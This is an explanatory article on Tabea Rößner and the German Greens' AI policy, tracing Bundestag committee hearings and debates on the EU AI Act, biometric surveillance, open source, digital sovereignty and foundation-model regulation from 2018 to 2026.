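# Tabea Rößner and the German Greens on AI: fundamental rights, digital sovereignty and open source

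## Who is Tabea Rößner, and how were Germany's positions on AI decided?

Tabea Rößner is a German journalist and politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. She sat in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, from 2009 to 2025, and chaired its Committee on Digital Affairs in her last term, which followed the 2021 election. During that term the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence, which sets duties according to how risky a use is. The Greens were then governing in the "traffic-light" coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP. Rößner's committee questioned the government about the AI Act, and a ministry under a Green minister gave many of the answers.

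Rößner worked in broadcasting before she entered the Bundestag, freelancing from 1991 for the public broadcasters Hessischer Rundfunk and ZDF and the private channel RTL. Her last job before parliament was duty and planning editor at ZDF, according to re:publica's 2017 conference profile, *Tabea Rößner*. She focused on media policy in her first two terms, and by 2017 she was the Green parliamentary group's spokesperson for media, the creative industries and digital infrastructure. After that year's election she moved to the Committee on Legal Affairs and Consumer Protection. She was also a substitute member of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) from 2018 to 2025, mostly for culture and media, according to PACE's page *Ms Tabea RÖSSNER*.

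Rößner continued to work on consumer protection as chair. Her *Stellenausschreibung* (2023), an advertisement for a research assistant, put digital consumer protection at the centre of the job. *Der Hausbesuch* (Treblin, 2026), a portrait for the newspaper taz, also identifies consumer rights as the work of her four terms. This background probably explains some of her questions about AI, which were often about who would enforce a rule.

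### What the chair of a committee can do

The Bundestag's parliamentary groups divide committee chairs according to group size. In 2025, according to the hospital journal das Krankenhaus (2025), the Council of Elders, which organises parliament's business, agreed which group could propose the Health Committee's chair, and the committee then installed that group's candidate. The Greens nominated Rößner to chair the Digital Affairs Committee in December 2021, but her position is not evidence that the committee shared Green views. Two years later, the Greens held five of its 34 full seats, compared with ten for the SPD, nine for the conservative CDU/CSU, and four each for the FDP and the far-right AfD.

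A chair mainly controls procedure. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023) records that Rößner opened a hearing in May 2023, introduced the experts and explained the time limits. In later rounds of questions, she would set the order of speakers under the rules of procedure and could shorten their time.

The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023), the minutes of a meeting on 13 December 2023, shows unusually well how German AI policy worked. Anke Domscheit-Berg, a member without a parliamentary group, asked for a yes or no on whether Germany would limit live facial recognition more strictly than the EU required. The government's representative said it was too early to tell. Rößner could not make the government answer, and she moved on to the next round when Domscheit-Berg's ninety seconds were up.

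The committee also could not decide what the AI Act would contain. It led on the subject in the Bundestag, but the European Parliament and the Council of member states make EU law, and the government holds Germany's seat in the Council. Article 23 of the German constitution requires the government to let the Bundestag state its opinion beforehand and to take that opinion into account, but it does not give members of the Bundestag a place in the negotiations.

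Rößner appears in the records in two roles because the chair is also an ordinary member of the committee. For most of the December 2023 meeting she was "Die Vorsitzende" (the chair), who called speakers and once reminded the ministries of a question they had not answered. When the Greens' turn came, she spoke for them, and the minutes list her by name and party. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU had just called the deal on the AI Act the "worst of both worlds". Rößner disagreed, saying it was right to finish the negotiations because the result gave legal certainty. She then asked how the government meant to organise supervision in a country with about 200 product-safety authorities.

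Rößner's statements as a Green member are much better evidence of her politics than her statements as committee chair, when she was speaking for the whole committee. In her opening remarks as chair in May 2024, for instance, she asked for legal certainty and little bureaucracy for companies, together with strong supervision, which any of the three coalition parties could have supported.

### Three hearings on AI

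The committee held three public hearings on AI in this period. Outside experts made short statements, and the groups, in order of size, then questioned them.

The hearing of 26 September 2022 dealt with the European Commission's draft of the AI Act, along with competitiveness and blockchain. It was meant to weigh the draft's opportunities and risks and to find out how Europe could keep high standards of data protection and digital rights. The cover of the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022) names Rößner as chair, but her deputy, Anna Kassautzki of the SPD, ran the session and gave the opening remarks.

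On 24 May 2023 the committee held a hearing on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or software. ChatGPT had been public for half a year, and the European Parliament was about to settle its position on the AI Act. Rößner said the task was to balance promoting innovation in Europe with controlling risks to fundamental rights, consumers, data protection and security. The committee heard from company founders, law professors, the federal data protection commissioner and the vice-president of the federal cybersecurity agency.

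By 15 May 2024 the European Parliament had passed the law, and the committee turned to what Germany could still decide for itself. Rößner said the committee had deliberately called in the experts before national legislation began. Their advice conflicted, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German start-up association saw little need for national additions and feared a patchwork of rules across Europe. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv wanted Germany to use its leeway to set up one central complaints office and ban private firms from remotely identifying people in public spaces.

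### What the AI Act regulates, and when it came

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few practices, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. High-risk systems are legal but carry strict duties. The maker of a program that ranks job applications, for example, must control the quality of the training data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. For a customer-service chatbot, the main duty is to ensure that people can tell they are dealing with a machine. A spam filter faces almost no new duties.

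Foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models, fit badly into this scheme because a model that can draft a job advertisement or explain a diagnosis has no single use to classify. The Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The main test for systemic risk is the computing power used in training, though the government told the committee in December 2023 that other criteria, such as the number of users, could also count. The main German dispute in late 2023 was over how strictly to regulate these models.

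At the 2022 hearing, the experts disagreed mostly about how much the draft would cover. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI standing in for the German AI industry association, argued that its definition covered all statistical methods and so, in effect, every pocket calculator. He also thought any Google search would count as high-risk. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, whose members test technical products for safety, replied that only 5 to 15 per cent of AI would be classed as high-risk and that the rest would face no significant restrictions. Bühler wanted more mandatory testing, from which TÜV companies would earn money. Angela Müller of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch defended a broad definition, saying that simple systems can also do serious damage. She pointed to a very basic one that a Dutch court had stopped on human rights grounds.

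Glauner's criticism of the definition was reasonable, and Michael Backes, who heads a German research centre for information security, agreed with it. The final text covers only systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce an output. The claim about Google searches was exaggerated, because the draft limited the high-risk class to listed uses and to products that already needed safety checks. Müller's objection is stronger, because a narrow definition would have left out crude scoring systems, which can still wrongly mark someone as a fraud suspect.

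The law took a little over three years:

- **April 2021:** the European Commission presents its proposal.
- **June 2023:** the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- **6 to 8 December 2023:** the fifth trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, ends in a political agreement.
- **March 2024:** the European Parliament passes the law.
- **May 2024:** the Council passes it too.
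- **1 August 2024:** the AI Act enters into force, twenty days after publication.

The law's rules were to apply in stages after it entered into force. At the May 2024 hearing, Rößner explained that the bans would apply after six months, the duties for general-purpose models after a year, most other rules after two years, and the rules for some high-risk systems after three.

### Who spoke for Germany

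Two ministries, run by different parties, led on the AI Act. The Greens held the Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action under Robert Habeck, who was also vice-chancellor. Franziska Brantner, a Green and one of Habeck's parliamentary state secretaries (roughly a junior minister), represented the ministry before Rößner's committee. Anna Christmann, a Green member of the Bundestag, was the ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, and in 2022 and 2023 she was also a substitute member of the committee. The FDP held the Ministry of Justice, which sent a senior official, Klaus Meyer-Cabri, to the December 2023 meeting.

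Volker Wissing, then of the FDP, led the Ministry for Digital and Transport Affairs, which dealt with AI mainly in G7 talks. Wissing told the committee that it was his idea to have the G7's digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. He believed that AI's safety risks could be managed only worldwide, and that a common code would also give companies equal conditions.

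The opposition thought this arrangement was absurd. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU said that the committee had just discussed the AI Act with two ministries and that the digital minister had played no part in it. Wissing answered that his ministry had an important role, that the G7 work was meant to prepare for the AI Act, and that the government agreed its positions quickly. Maik Außendorf of the Greens said he was glad that several ministries shared the work, because each had achieved more than the previous government's minister of state for digital affairs.

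Brandl also asked who had negotiated for Germany in Brussels. Brantner explained that the country holding the Council's rotating presidency, then Spain, negotiates for all member states on a mandate they have agreed beforehand. Germany could shape the mandate and look for allies, and it did so in November 2023 with a joint paper with France and Italy on foundation models. The idea came from a meeting of the three economics ministers in Rome, but Meyer-Cabri insisted that on the German side the paper came from the whole government, not one ministry.

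This influence had limits. Meyer-Cabri said Germany wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places but found no majority for one in the Council. Germany recorded its view in a formal statement, and the negotiators settled on a ban with a few exceptions for serious crimes, subject to a judge's approval. Brantner was more positive about the overall result and said the joint paper had made a noticeable difference. She was assessing her own government's work, five days after the deal and before anyone in the room had seen the full text.

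Statements by a Green in government are therefore an imperfect guide to what the Greens wanted. Brantner was defending a position that the FDP had helped to write. When Barbara Benkstein of the AfD brought up Wissing's remark that a failure of the AI Act would not be so dramatic and that what mattered was getting it right, Brantner replied that Wissing was of course right about needing a good result. Rößner and the rest of the Green group supported the same government but had more freedom to say where they disagreed.

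### The change of government in 2025

The coalition collapsed on 6 November 2024, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his FDP finance minister, Christian Lindner, after months of argument over the budget, as Das Parlament, the Bundestag's newspaper, reported. Rößner had already announced in July that she would not stand again. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 80. Sitzung* (2025) still lists her as chair on 29 January 2025, less than four weeks before the election of 23 February.

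All three coalition parties lost votes. Paula Piechotta, a Green member of the Bundestag, gives the figures in *25 Thesen und Ueberlegungen zur BTW2025* (2025). The FDP fell to 4.33 per cent, below the five per cent a party normally needs to enter parliament, and lost all its seats, as Das Parlament confirmed. The Greens fell about three points to 11.6 per cent. They stayed in the Bundestag but went into opposition.

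The new coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD set up a separate ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation. The ministry went to Karsten Wildberger, a CDU nominee who belonged to no party, according to *abgeordneten check*, a guide to the new parliament from the renewable energy association BEE. For the Greens, Rebecca Lenhard, a new member from Nuremberg, took over digital policy. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the party, lists artificial intelligence and digital sovereignty among her responsibilities in its profile *Rebecca Lenhard*.

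## What did Rößner and the Greens want AI policy to protect and to build?

The Greens set out much of their AI programme in 2018, when they were in opposition and the federal government was preparing an AI strategy. Rößner was the third signatory of their draft motion for the Bundestag. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Christmann, Janecek and colleagues argued that Germany and Europe had to be able to research and build AI themselves to shape it by their own rules and avoid depending on American or Chinese suppliers. They also wrote that a consistent legal framework was necessary for using AI and would not hold it back. Rößner was still making that argument five years later.

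The Greens wanted 100 million euros in 2019 alone for independent, non-profit institutes that could pay competitive salaries and buy computing power, while the government planned to spend 500,000 euros on a Franco-German research network. They also proposed a foundation for sustainable and social uses of digital technology, with a focus on AI, because such projects often do not earn the returns that ordinary investors expect. The proposal reflected the idea of public-interest AI, which serves society or the environment and not only commercial ends. The Greens' examples included early detection of cancer, traffic control, farming and power grids that can take in more renewable energy.

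To protect rights, Rößner and the Greens wanted stricter rules where software could do more harm, which is also the principle of the later AI Act. Anyone using a learning algorithm to decide on public benefits, education, health care or credit would have to make the decision traceable and disclose the data that went into it. Less sensitive uses might only need to be checked when someone suspected a fault. People would be able to challenge automated decisions in court, and consumer associations could take action against discrimination. The Greens also thought that automated decisions could turn out less discriminatory than human ones.

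The passage on facial recognition is milder than the party's later demands. Security agencies would have to follow the rulings of the European Court of Justice and the German Constitutional Court, and lawmakers might need to give them clear and limited powers. Christmann and colleagues did not call for a ban. They went further on weapons, asking the government to work for an international ban on lethal systems that select and attack targets autonomously. They also wanted a UN summit on AI, modelled on the climate conferences.

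### Rößner's demands in November 2023

By the autumn of 2023 the AI Act was nearly finished, and the left-wing party Die Linke asked the Bundestag to commit the government to a stricter version. Anna Kassautzki chaired the committee's debate on 8 November, so Rößner could speak as a Green rather than as chair. Her speech, recorded in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), covers most of what she wanted from the law.

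Rößner wanted to ban facial recognition in public spaces and emotion recognition software, which infers feelings from, for example, a face or voice. She said the Greens had long wanted a register of the AI that public authorities use. Without one, people who are refused a benefit can't easily find out that software played a part. She supported labels on AI-generated content because generative AI speeds up disinformation campaigns, and she wanted more digital and media education in schools and beyond. She backed the Greens in the European Parliament on sustainability and copyright. She agreed with Die Linke on much of this but not on classing all foundation models as high-risk, and the Greens voted against the motion.

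Greens in government were more cautious on some of these points. Parsa Marvi of the SPD, whose assessment Rößner largely shared, wanted copyright protection in the AI Act itself, with developers disclosing their use of protected works. Anna Christmann, answering for the economics ministry in the same debate, treated copyright as a separate matter that the EU could revisit in 2026. In December, Franziska Brantner would not say whether the government planned to list all state uses of AI in the register or only the high-risk ones.

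The ban on emotion recognition was also narrower than Rößner's wording. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU had objected to a general ban, citing a project in southern Germany that used the technology with autistic children. The final law's medical exception seems a sensible answer to that example. But the ban applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, and not in other places such as shops.

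Kemmer had also complained that Die Linke's motion was only about bans and regulation. Rößner replied that regulation creates legal certainty, which companies want too. Surveys showed that only about 15 per cent of companies used AI, she said, and more would probably do so if they knew the rules. For example, a company that wants software for sorting job applications does not know whether a court will hold it liable for discrimination, or whether the EU will ban the product a year after the purchase. Once the law states what the supplier must document and what the employer must check, the company can work out the cost and decide.

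This is plausible, but the 15 per cent figure does not show that legal uncertainty held companies back. A lack of skills, or of any obvious use for AI, would explain it just as well. The argument is also little help in deciding how strict the rules should be, since even a total ban would give companies complete certainty. And the AI Act postponed much of that certainty, because its technical standards still had to be written. When Rößner asked in December who would write them and by when, Brantner described a consensus procedure among companies, consumers and other groups, admitted that this was not trivial, and gave no date.

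### Facial recognition, live and from recordings

The ban on facial recognition was the hardest of Rößner's demands to reconcile with government policy. The technical term is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. In real-time use, cameras in a place such as a railway station compare each passing face with a list of wanted people, and police can act while the person is still there. In retrospective use, police compare faces later, on stored recordings. The government that included the Greens opposed real-time use but accepted retrospective use.

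Petra Sitte of Die Linke told the committee on 8 November that retrospective recognition would bring in blanket surveillance through the back door, contrary to the coalition treaty. She asked whether the government considered criticism from almost 30 civil-society organisations baseless. Christmann said EU law should rule out real-time identification in public spaces. She said the government took a more nuanced view of retrospective use because police needed to be able to analyse evidence. She did not address the coalition treaty.

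A week later Anke Domscheit-Berg, then still in Die Linke's group, asked whether "retrospective" use started after a minute, half an hour or a day, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023). Malte Büttner of the Ministry of Justice said it started once the recording was complete. Domscheit-Berg said that would be one second later. Büttner disagreed, and he later explained that treating every single frame as a finished recording, in order to identify everyone in it, would still count as real-time use. He conceded that the term was not ideal.

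The government's main defence was that a retrospective search has a specific purpose. Büttner said it begins with a concrete question about a particular person, whereas live identification picks out huge numbers of people. Christmann made the same distinction, between mass surveillance without cause and examining specific footage for a specific reason.

Domscheit-Berg answered with an example in which cameras record every demonstration, market square and department store, and a police officer compares the recordings with a database of offenders the next day. The search would have a specific reason, because the officer is looking for particular people, but the software would still have to examine the faces of everyone who was there. Büttner said the government shared the fears of the more than 30 NGOs that had written an open letter, and opposed blanket surveillance. Domscheit-Berg pointed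 out that the NGOs were complaining about retrospective recognition. Rößner, who was chairing, then told her that her time was up.

Domscheit-Berg had the stronger argument in this exchange. The government's distinction rules out scanning a crowd for no reason, but it does not limit how much the police record beforehand or how many bystanders they scan. People who expect the police to search the footage later may stay away from a demonstration, just as they would if the cameras were live. The government's case is much stronger where investigators already have footage of a serious crime and want to identify one person in it. A lot therefore depends on the safeguards, and even the coalition was not satisfied with them. Armand Zorn of the SPD asked twice whether a judge would have to approve a search, and got no clear answer.

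After the final negotiations in December, Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry told the committee that, as far as the government had heard, judges would also have to approve retrospective searches, which he called a very important bolt against loopholes. The law adopted in 2024 is weaker. Police normally need approval from a court or an administrative authority, but Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, a motion by Die Linke, that they don't need it to identify a suspect for the first time. Finding an unknown suspect in footage of a demonstration would fall under that exemption. The law does forbid untargeted police searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, which rules out the most extreme version of Domscheit-Berg's example.

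Critics were also dissatisfied with the rules on live identification. AlgorithmWatch's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), an open letter to members of the Bundestag, warned that the many exceptions for police and security agencies would encourage states to build more surveillance. Vogtschmidt and colleagues complain that police may identify someone live on mere suspicion of an offence, but they leave out that the exception covers only serious crimes. Their better point is that scanning a crowd involves so many innocent people that even a low error rate produces many false matches. If a system wrongly flags one person in a thousand, a station with 100,000 passengers a day will have about 100 false alarms.

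EU law sets only a minimum here, so Germany could be stricter. It would need to change more than one law, because criminal procedure is a federal matter while the states have their own police laws. Instead, live recognition went into regular use around Frankfurt's main station in the summer of 2025, which Die Linke says was the first such case in Germany.

Rößner's position on retrospective use is unclear. On 8 November she spoke of banning facial recognition in public spaces, without distinguishing live from recorded images, so her words would cover both. On 15 November she criticised a CDU/CSU motion for ignoring biometric mass surveillance, but did not question the government's position in her speech. Her Green colleague Tobias Bacherle praised Germany in December for defending civil rights in the negotiations. Neither openly opposed the compromise their own government had accepted.

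### Open source, sovereignty and the climate

Rößner's clearest account of what she wanted to build is in a paper about climate policy. In *Digitalisierung zum Treiber des Klimaschutzes machen!*, Rößner, Außendorf and colleagues (2022) called for a law on sustainable digitalisation. Rößner was the first of eight authors, all Greens from the Bundestag and the European Parliament. They estimated that digital technology already caused 2 to 4 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, and that digital infrastructure could use about 6 per cent of Germany's electricity by 2030.

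They wanted European energy-efficiency standards for AI, which would need agreed ways of measuring the electricity a model uses in training and daily operation. Until the standards existed, manufacturers would have to assess the environmental effects of their products themselves. Public authorities would make sustainability an important criterion when buying AI. They also wanted public money for AI that helps fight climate change or adapt to it, and for research on AI's own environmental impact, such as the work of an AI laboratory at the Federal Environment Agency.

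The same paper includes Rößner's position on open source, which means software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Its principle of "Public Money – Public Code" meant that developers should publish software under a free licence if the state pays for it. A city could then adopt a program that another city had already paid for, and hire a different company to maintain it. Rößner and colleagues justified this mainly by sustainability, because reuse saves work and resources. They also demanded interoperability, which means common technical standards that let a buyer replace one supplier's AI with another's. They argued that a few large corporations dominated the market and that customers could otherwise be locked in.

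The broader aim behind these demands is digital sovereignty, the ability of a state, its companies and its citizens to use and shape digital technology without depending on a few foreign suppliers. The Greens saw it as a way to protect rights as well as an economic goal. An authority that can switch suppliers can more easily insist on data protection, and outside experts can check open source code for faults.

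These benefits are limited. An AI system's code does not show whether its training data were biased, so the 2018 demand to disclose the data behind a decision was still necessary. Open source also does not stop a government from misusing software. It could monitor a demonstration with a German open-source facial recognition program just as well as with an American one.

The government did not follow its own policy very closely. Its digital strategy relied on open source to reduce dependence, but on 13 December 2023 Domscheit-Berg told Volker Wissing, citing his ministry's written answer to one of her questions, that the ministry had awarded only 0.5 per cent of its software development contracts, worth 22 million euros in total, as open source. If that share refers to value, it comes to about 110,000 euros. Wissing said he wanted to increase the share but had no specific target, according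 to the Bundestag's minutes.

The figure covers software of all kinds and comes from a ministry that the FDP ran, so it is weak evidence about the Greens. It does show that a promise to favour open source means little without a target or a procurement rule. Rößner chaired the meeting and did not comment. Not all Greens in government were enthusiastic about open source. At the same meeting, Brantner said the government was critical of the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, a dispute that was partly about safety.

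### The motions of 2025 and 2026

After Rößner left the Bundestag, the Greens, back in opposition, presented two long motions on AI. The motions show how the party's position developed, but Rößner signed neither.

In October 2025 the Greens dropped the distinction their ministers had defended between real-time and retrospective biometric identification. In *Vertrauenswürdige Künstliche Intelligenz ermöglichen*, Lenhard, von Notz and colleagues (2025) wanted Germany to rule out both kinds of AI-based identification in public spaces, arguing that it destroyed anonymity and was incompatible with a free state under the rule of law. Brantner, one of the signatories, had said two years earlier that the outcome on biometrics was very close to what the government had asked for, which included keeping retrospective use legal. She was then speaking for a three-party coalition, so she may not have changed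 her mind.

The new position has an exception. The Greens accepted that police might sometimes need to identify an individual suspect after a very serious crime, for example by comparing a picture with images on the internet. But they opposed the interior minister's plans for such comparisons, because these would require a database of faces collected indiscriminately online, which the AI Act prohibits. An expert report for AlgorithmWatch, which Die Linke cites in its 2026 motion, found that searching the internet in this way is not practicable without a database. If that is right, the Greens' exception may be impossible to use in most cases. The Greens admitted that it was unclear whether a lawful technical solution existed, and suggested that security agencies look for one in a supervised test environment.

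Most of the other demands were about enforcement. The Greens wanted enough staff for the Federal Network Agency, which was to supervise the AI Act, and deadlines for handling complaints. They again demanded a public register, this time as an expansion of an existing catalogue of AI in the federal administration, with information on how each system affects fundamental rights. They wanted penalties for unlabelled deepfakes and opposed any delay to the AI Act. They also repeated Rößner's argument about legal certainty, this time as a reason for Germany to pass its own implementing law quickly.

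*Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026), the Green group's motion of 2 July 2026, is mainly about the economy. It calls for at least 100 billion euros over the coming years for AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it needs, through a European competitiveness fund. This is a thousand times the sum in the 2018 motion, but the comparison is rough because the earlier figure was one year of German funding for research institutes. The Greens saw better chances in smaller, specialised models for industry, where German companies have valuable data and need less computing power, and did not want to spend all the money on competing to build ever larger models.

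The case for sovereignty had also become more urgent. The Greens wrote that in June 2026 the US government had put Anthropic's newest models under export controls, and that foreign users had lost access. The main worry in 2018 had been that Europe would have to live with technology built on other people's values, but now there was also the worry that the technology might become unavailable. The Greens demanded a full inventory of Germany's digital dependencies, with binding timetables for reducing the critical ones.

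The Greens made open source part of their industrial policy by proposing that the state act as an "anchor customer" for trustworthy European and open-source AI, a large early buyer whose orders give young companies income and a reference to show other clients. Only 7 per cent of German start-ups had ever won a public contract, according to a study the Greens cite. However, "European" and "open source" are different criteria. If a ministry runs an open American or Chinese model on its own servers, no foreign government can easily switch it off, but European companies do not benefit from the order as the Greens intended. Lenhard and colleagues do not say which criterion should come first.

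The 2026 motion still addressed rights. In it, the Greens referred back to their demands of October 2025, asked for binding employee participation where AI assesses performance or prepares personnel decisions, and wanted anti-discrimination law to cover automated decisions explicitly. But they did not mention facial recognition, or again propose the foundation they had wanted in 2018 for projects that investors would not fund. They now treated sustainable AI chiefly as a market in which Germany should lead the world.

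## Where did the Greens differ from the FDP and the CDU/CSU?

The FDP and the CDU/CSU also wanted Europe to build more AI, and in 2023 both accepted that there would be an AI Act. They differed from the Greens over how strictly the law should treat foundation models, what the police could do with facial recognition, who should enforce the rules, and how easily developers could use personal data. The FDP was close to the Greens on surveillance and close to the CDU/CSU on models. In late 2023 the positions were roughly these:

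| | Greens | FDP | CDU/CSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foundation models** | Duties that rise with risk, plus copyright rules | Light regulation and a global code of conduct | Documentation duties for the largest developers only, no copyright rules in the AI Act |
| **Surveillance** | Ban facial recognition in public spaces | Protect civil rights, ban emotion recognition more widely | No demands in its motion |
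| **Oversight** | An EU authority and a clear national structure | Little bureaucracy | Uniform enforcement without large EU authorities |
| **Personal data** | Strict data protection | More use in some cases, within limits | A special legal basis for AI developers |

### The CDU/CSU's motion of July 2023

The CDU/CSU parliamentary group set out its case in a 2023 motion, *Europäische KI-Verordnung*. The group wrote that about 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and 15 per cent from China. It feared that Germany would miss one of the most important technologies of the time, and that Europeans would end up only buying models that others had built. Reinhard Brandl presented the motion to Rößner's committee on 15 November. He said that how to get more European models was a better question than how best to regulate the few that existed.

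Brandl was right that Europe was far behind, but the AI Act can't have caused this, because it was not yet law. It also applies to American companies that sell in Europe. The argument is stronger when it is about small companies, because the same paperwork costs them relatively more than it costs large ones. If documenting a model takes five lawyers, that is a much heavier burden for a start-up with thirty employees than for Google. The figures came from a feasibility study for LEAM, an initiative to build large AI models in Europe. In the same motion, the CDU/CSU asked the government to support LEAM or similar projects.

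Most of the motion is a list of changes to the European Parliament's draft. The CDU/CSU wanted a narrower definition of AI, centred on machine learning, and a wider exemption for research. It also wanted to remove the targeting of job advertisements from the high-risk list and delete a new duty to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights. It thought the Act already covered this and the new requirements were far too detailed. The final law still treats the targeting of job advertisements as high-risk, and it still requires public authorities and some companies to carry out the assessment.

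Rößner replied briefly, speaking as a Green. According to the Bundestag's minutes, she said the CDU/CSU was inconsistent because it wanted uniform enforcement across the EU but no EU authority to ensure it. She also said the motion did not address biometric mass surveillance or sustainability.

Rößner's first criticism was her best. The CDU/CSU had itself complained that strict and fragmented supervision of data protection put Germany at a disadvantage, and the EU leaves that supervision mostly to national authorities. She exaggerated slightly, since the CDU/CSU had rejected "large" authorities in Brussels, not necessarily small ones. But the CDU/CSU did not explain how else 27 countries would apply the law in the same way.

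Rößner was also right that the motion does not mention surveillance. She was wrong, at least literally, that it leaves out sustainability, though she would have liked its proposals even less than an omission. The CDU/CSU wanted to delete environmental harm as a reason for classing a system as high-risk, reduce the duty to record energy use, and relax the environmental conditions for sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision.

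### Why the FDP voted with the Greens

Maximilian Mordhorst of the FDP agreed with much of the motion. He shared the CDU/CSU's worry that Germany would fall behind, and complained mainly that the CDU/CSU had not done more about AI when it was in government. But he called civil rights a great dividing line between the two parties, saying that the CDU/CSU had again neglected these rights and that they mattered wherever the state or large corporations used AI. The FDP voted with the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke to reject the motion, while the AfD abstained.

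After the deal on the AI Act, the FDP members returned to the subject with questions that Rößner could also have asked. On 13 December Mordhorst asked whether other EU countries might find loopholes for surveillance, which would also affect Germans who travelled there. He thought the ban on emotion recognition should have gone beyond workplaces and educational institutions. Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, also of the FDP, asked whether Germany could ban facial recognition by itself, and whether the federal government or the states would have to do it.

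In government, however, the FDP was no stricter than the Greens on facial recognition. It ran the Ministry of Justice, whose officials defended using the technology on recordings. Like the Greens, it did not break with the government over this.

Mordhorst also objected to the CDU/CSU's plans to make personal data easier to use. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires anyone who processes personal data to have one of several legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A company that wants to train a model on old customer emails has to work out whether one of these grounds applies, and a court may later disagree. The CDU/CSU wanted to link the AI Act to the GDPR through a *lex specialis*, a special rule that takes precedence over the general one. Mordhorst said that using more personal data could be right in some places,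 but would get completely out of hand without limits.

That seems fair. A special rule would have given developers the legal certainty that Rößner wanted for companies, but the CDU/CSU did not say which data it would cover or how it would protect the people described in them. Rößner did not mention the proposal in her reply. Later in the same meeting, her colleague Maik Außendorf asked the labour ministry how it would stop training data from German public bodies flowing to other countries, especially the United States, where data protection standards differ. His question fits the Greens' general line but does not address the CDU/CSU's proposal, which was about whether developers may use data in the first place.

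### The dispute over foundation models

In the autumn of 2023, the parties disagreed about foundation models, and so did the Greens among themselves. The argument reached the committee on 8 November, when Die Linke proposed treating all foundation models and other multi-purpose AI as high-risk systems. This would have held their makers to the strictest duties for permitted AI, whatever the models were used for. Die Linke also wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system before it went on sale.

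No other group agreed. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU said that the risk depended on the specific use, so a blanket classification made no sense under the AI Act's logic. Funke-Kaiser called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology and predicted that companies would stop developing foundation models in Europe. He wanted to focus more on AI's opportunities without ignoring the risks, and thought the G7's code of conduct was the really important step because it was global.

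Rößner was much friendlier about the motion, but she too thought Die Linke had gone too far on this central question. She wanted a balanced solution, flexible enough to adapt to future developments. According to the Bundestag's minutes, she supported the risk-based approach of the Greens in the European Parliament, which she compared to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, all platforms have some duties, and those with more than 45 million users in the EU have more, such as assessing the risks their services pose to society. Applied to AI, this would mean basic duties for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful.

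The CDU/CSU had pointed to the same law in its July motion and wanted documentation duties only for very large developers, which the EU would list using clear criteria. Smaller developers would only have to follow the rules for systems that are not high-risk. Rößner and the CDU/CSU therefore agreed on the basic design, though neither said so in November. They differed over how much to ask of developers and over copyright. Rößner supported the European Greens' copyright demands, while the CDU/CSU wanted to take copyright duties out of the AI Act and leave the subject to the EU's copyright directive.

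Kemmer's objection to Die Linke is convincing. A model that suggests recipes does not need the same controls as one that ranks job applicants, even if both run on the same technology. But regulating only the use has a weakness too, because a fault in a foundation model can spread to every product that other companies build on it, and those companies often can't inspect the model. Petra Sitte of Die Linke asked when legal responsibility passes from the provider of a system such as ChatGPT to the user, but the government did not answer.

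### The three-country paper

By then the German government was moving away from detailed duties for models. On 15 November Anna Christmann, the Green commissioner at the economics ministry, said the government wanted to separate the development of models from their use. Developers would have to be transparent and provide some general information, while the AI Act's main rules would apply to particular uses.

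Joana Cotar, who belonged to no parliamentary group, then told Christmann that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio feared Germany, France and others were torpedoing the negotiations to protect national champions such as Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. Christmann did not discuss Aleph Alpha, but said the government wanted to finish the negotiations quickly and give developers in Europe the best possible conditions.

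Germany, France and Italy put this position into their joint paper later that month. They proposed regulated self-regulation, under which makers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry later described it as compulsory self-regulation for an especially fast-moving field. The case for it is that companies and regulators can update a code much faster than the EU can change a law. The drawback is that the companies with the most to lose from strict rules would help write the codes.

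The paper put Greens on opposite sides of the negotiations. The whole government, including its Green ministers, supported it, while the Greens in the European Parliament had pushed for the binding duties that the three governments now wanted to replace with codes. Rößner had sided with the European Greens on 8 November. When the committee discussed the paper on 13 December, she asked questions on behalf of the Greens but did not mention it. Her colleague Tobias Bacherle thanked the ministries for averting one or two threatened blockades of the negotiations, but did not say who had threatened them.

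### The December compromise

The negotiators set the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, and models above it face the stricter duties. Franziska Brantner of the economics ministry said she had heard that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above the threshold.

Parsa Marvi of the SPD said that the three countries had at first wanted to keep foundation models out of the AI Act. Brantner denied this. According to the Bundestag's minutes, she said the government had only wanted codes of practice for smaller models, and that the negotiators had adopted exactly this approach for models without systemic risk. She was also glad that the law did not cover research and development, and that small companies would get the information they needed from model makers. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model may be liable for it, so it has to know what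 the model can and can't do.

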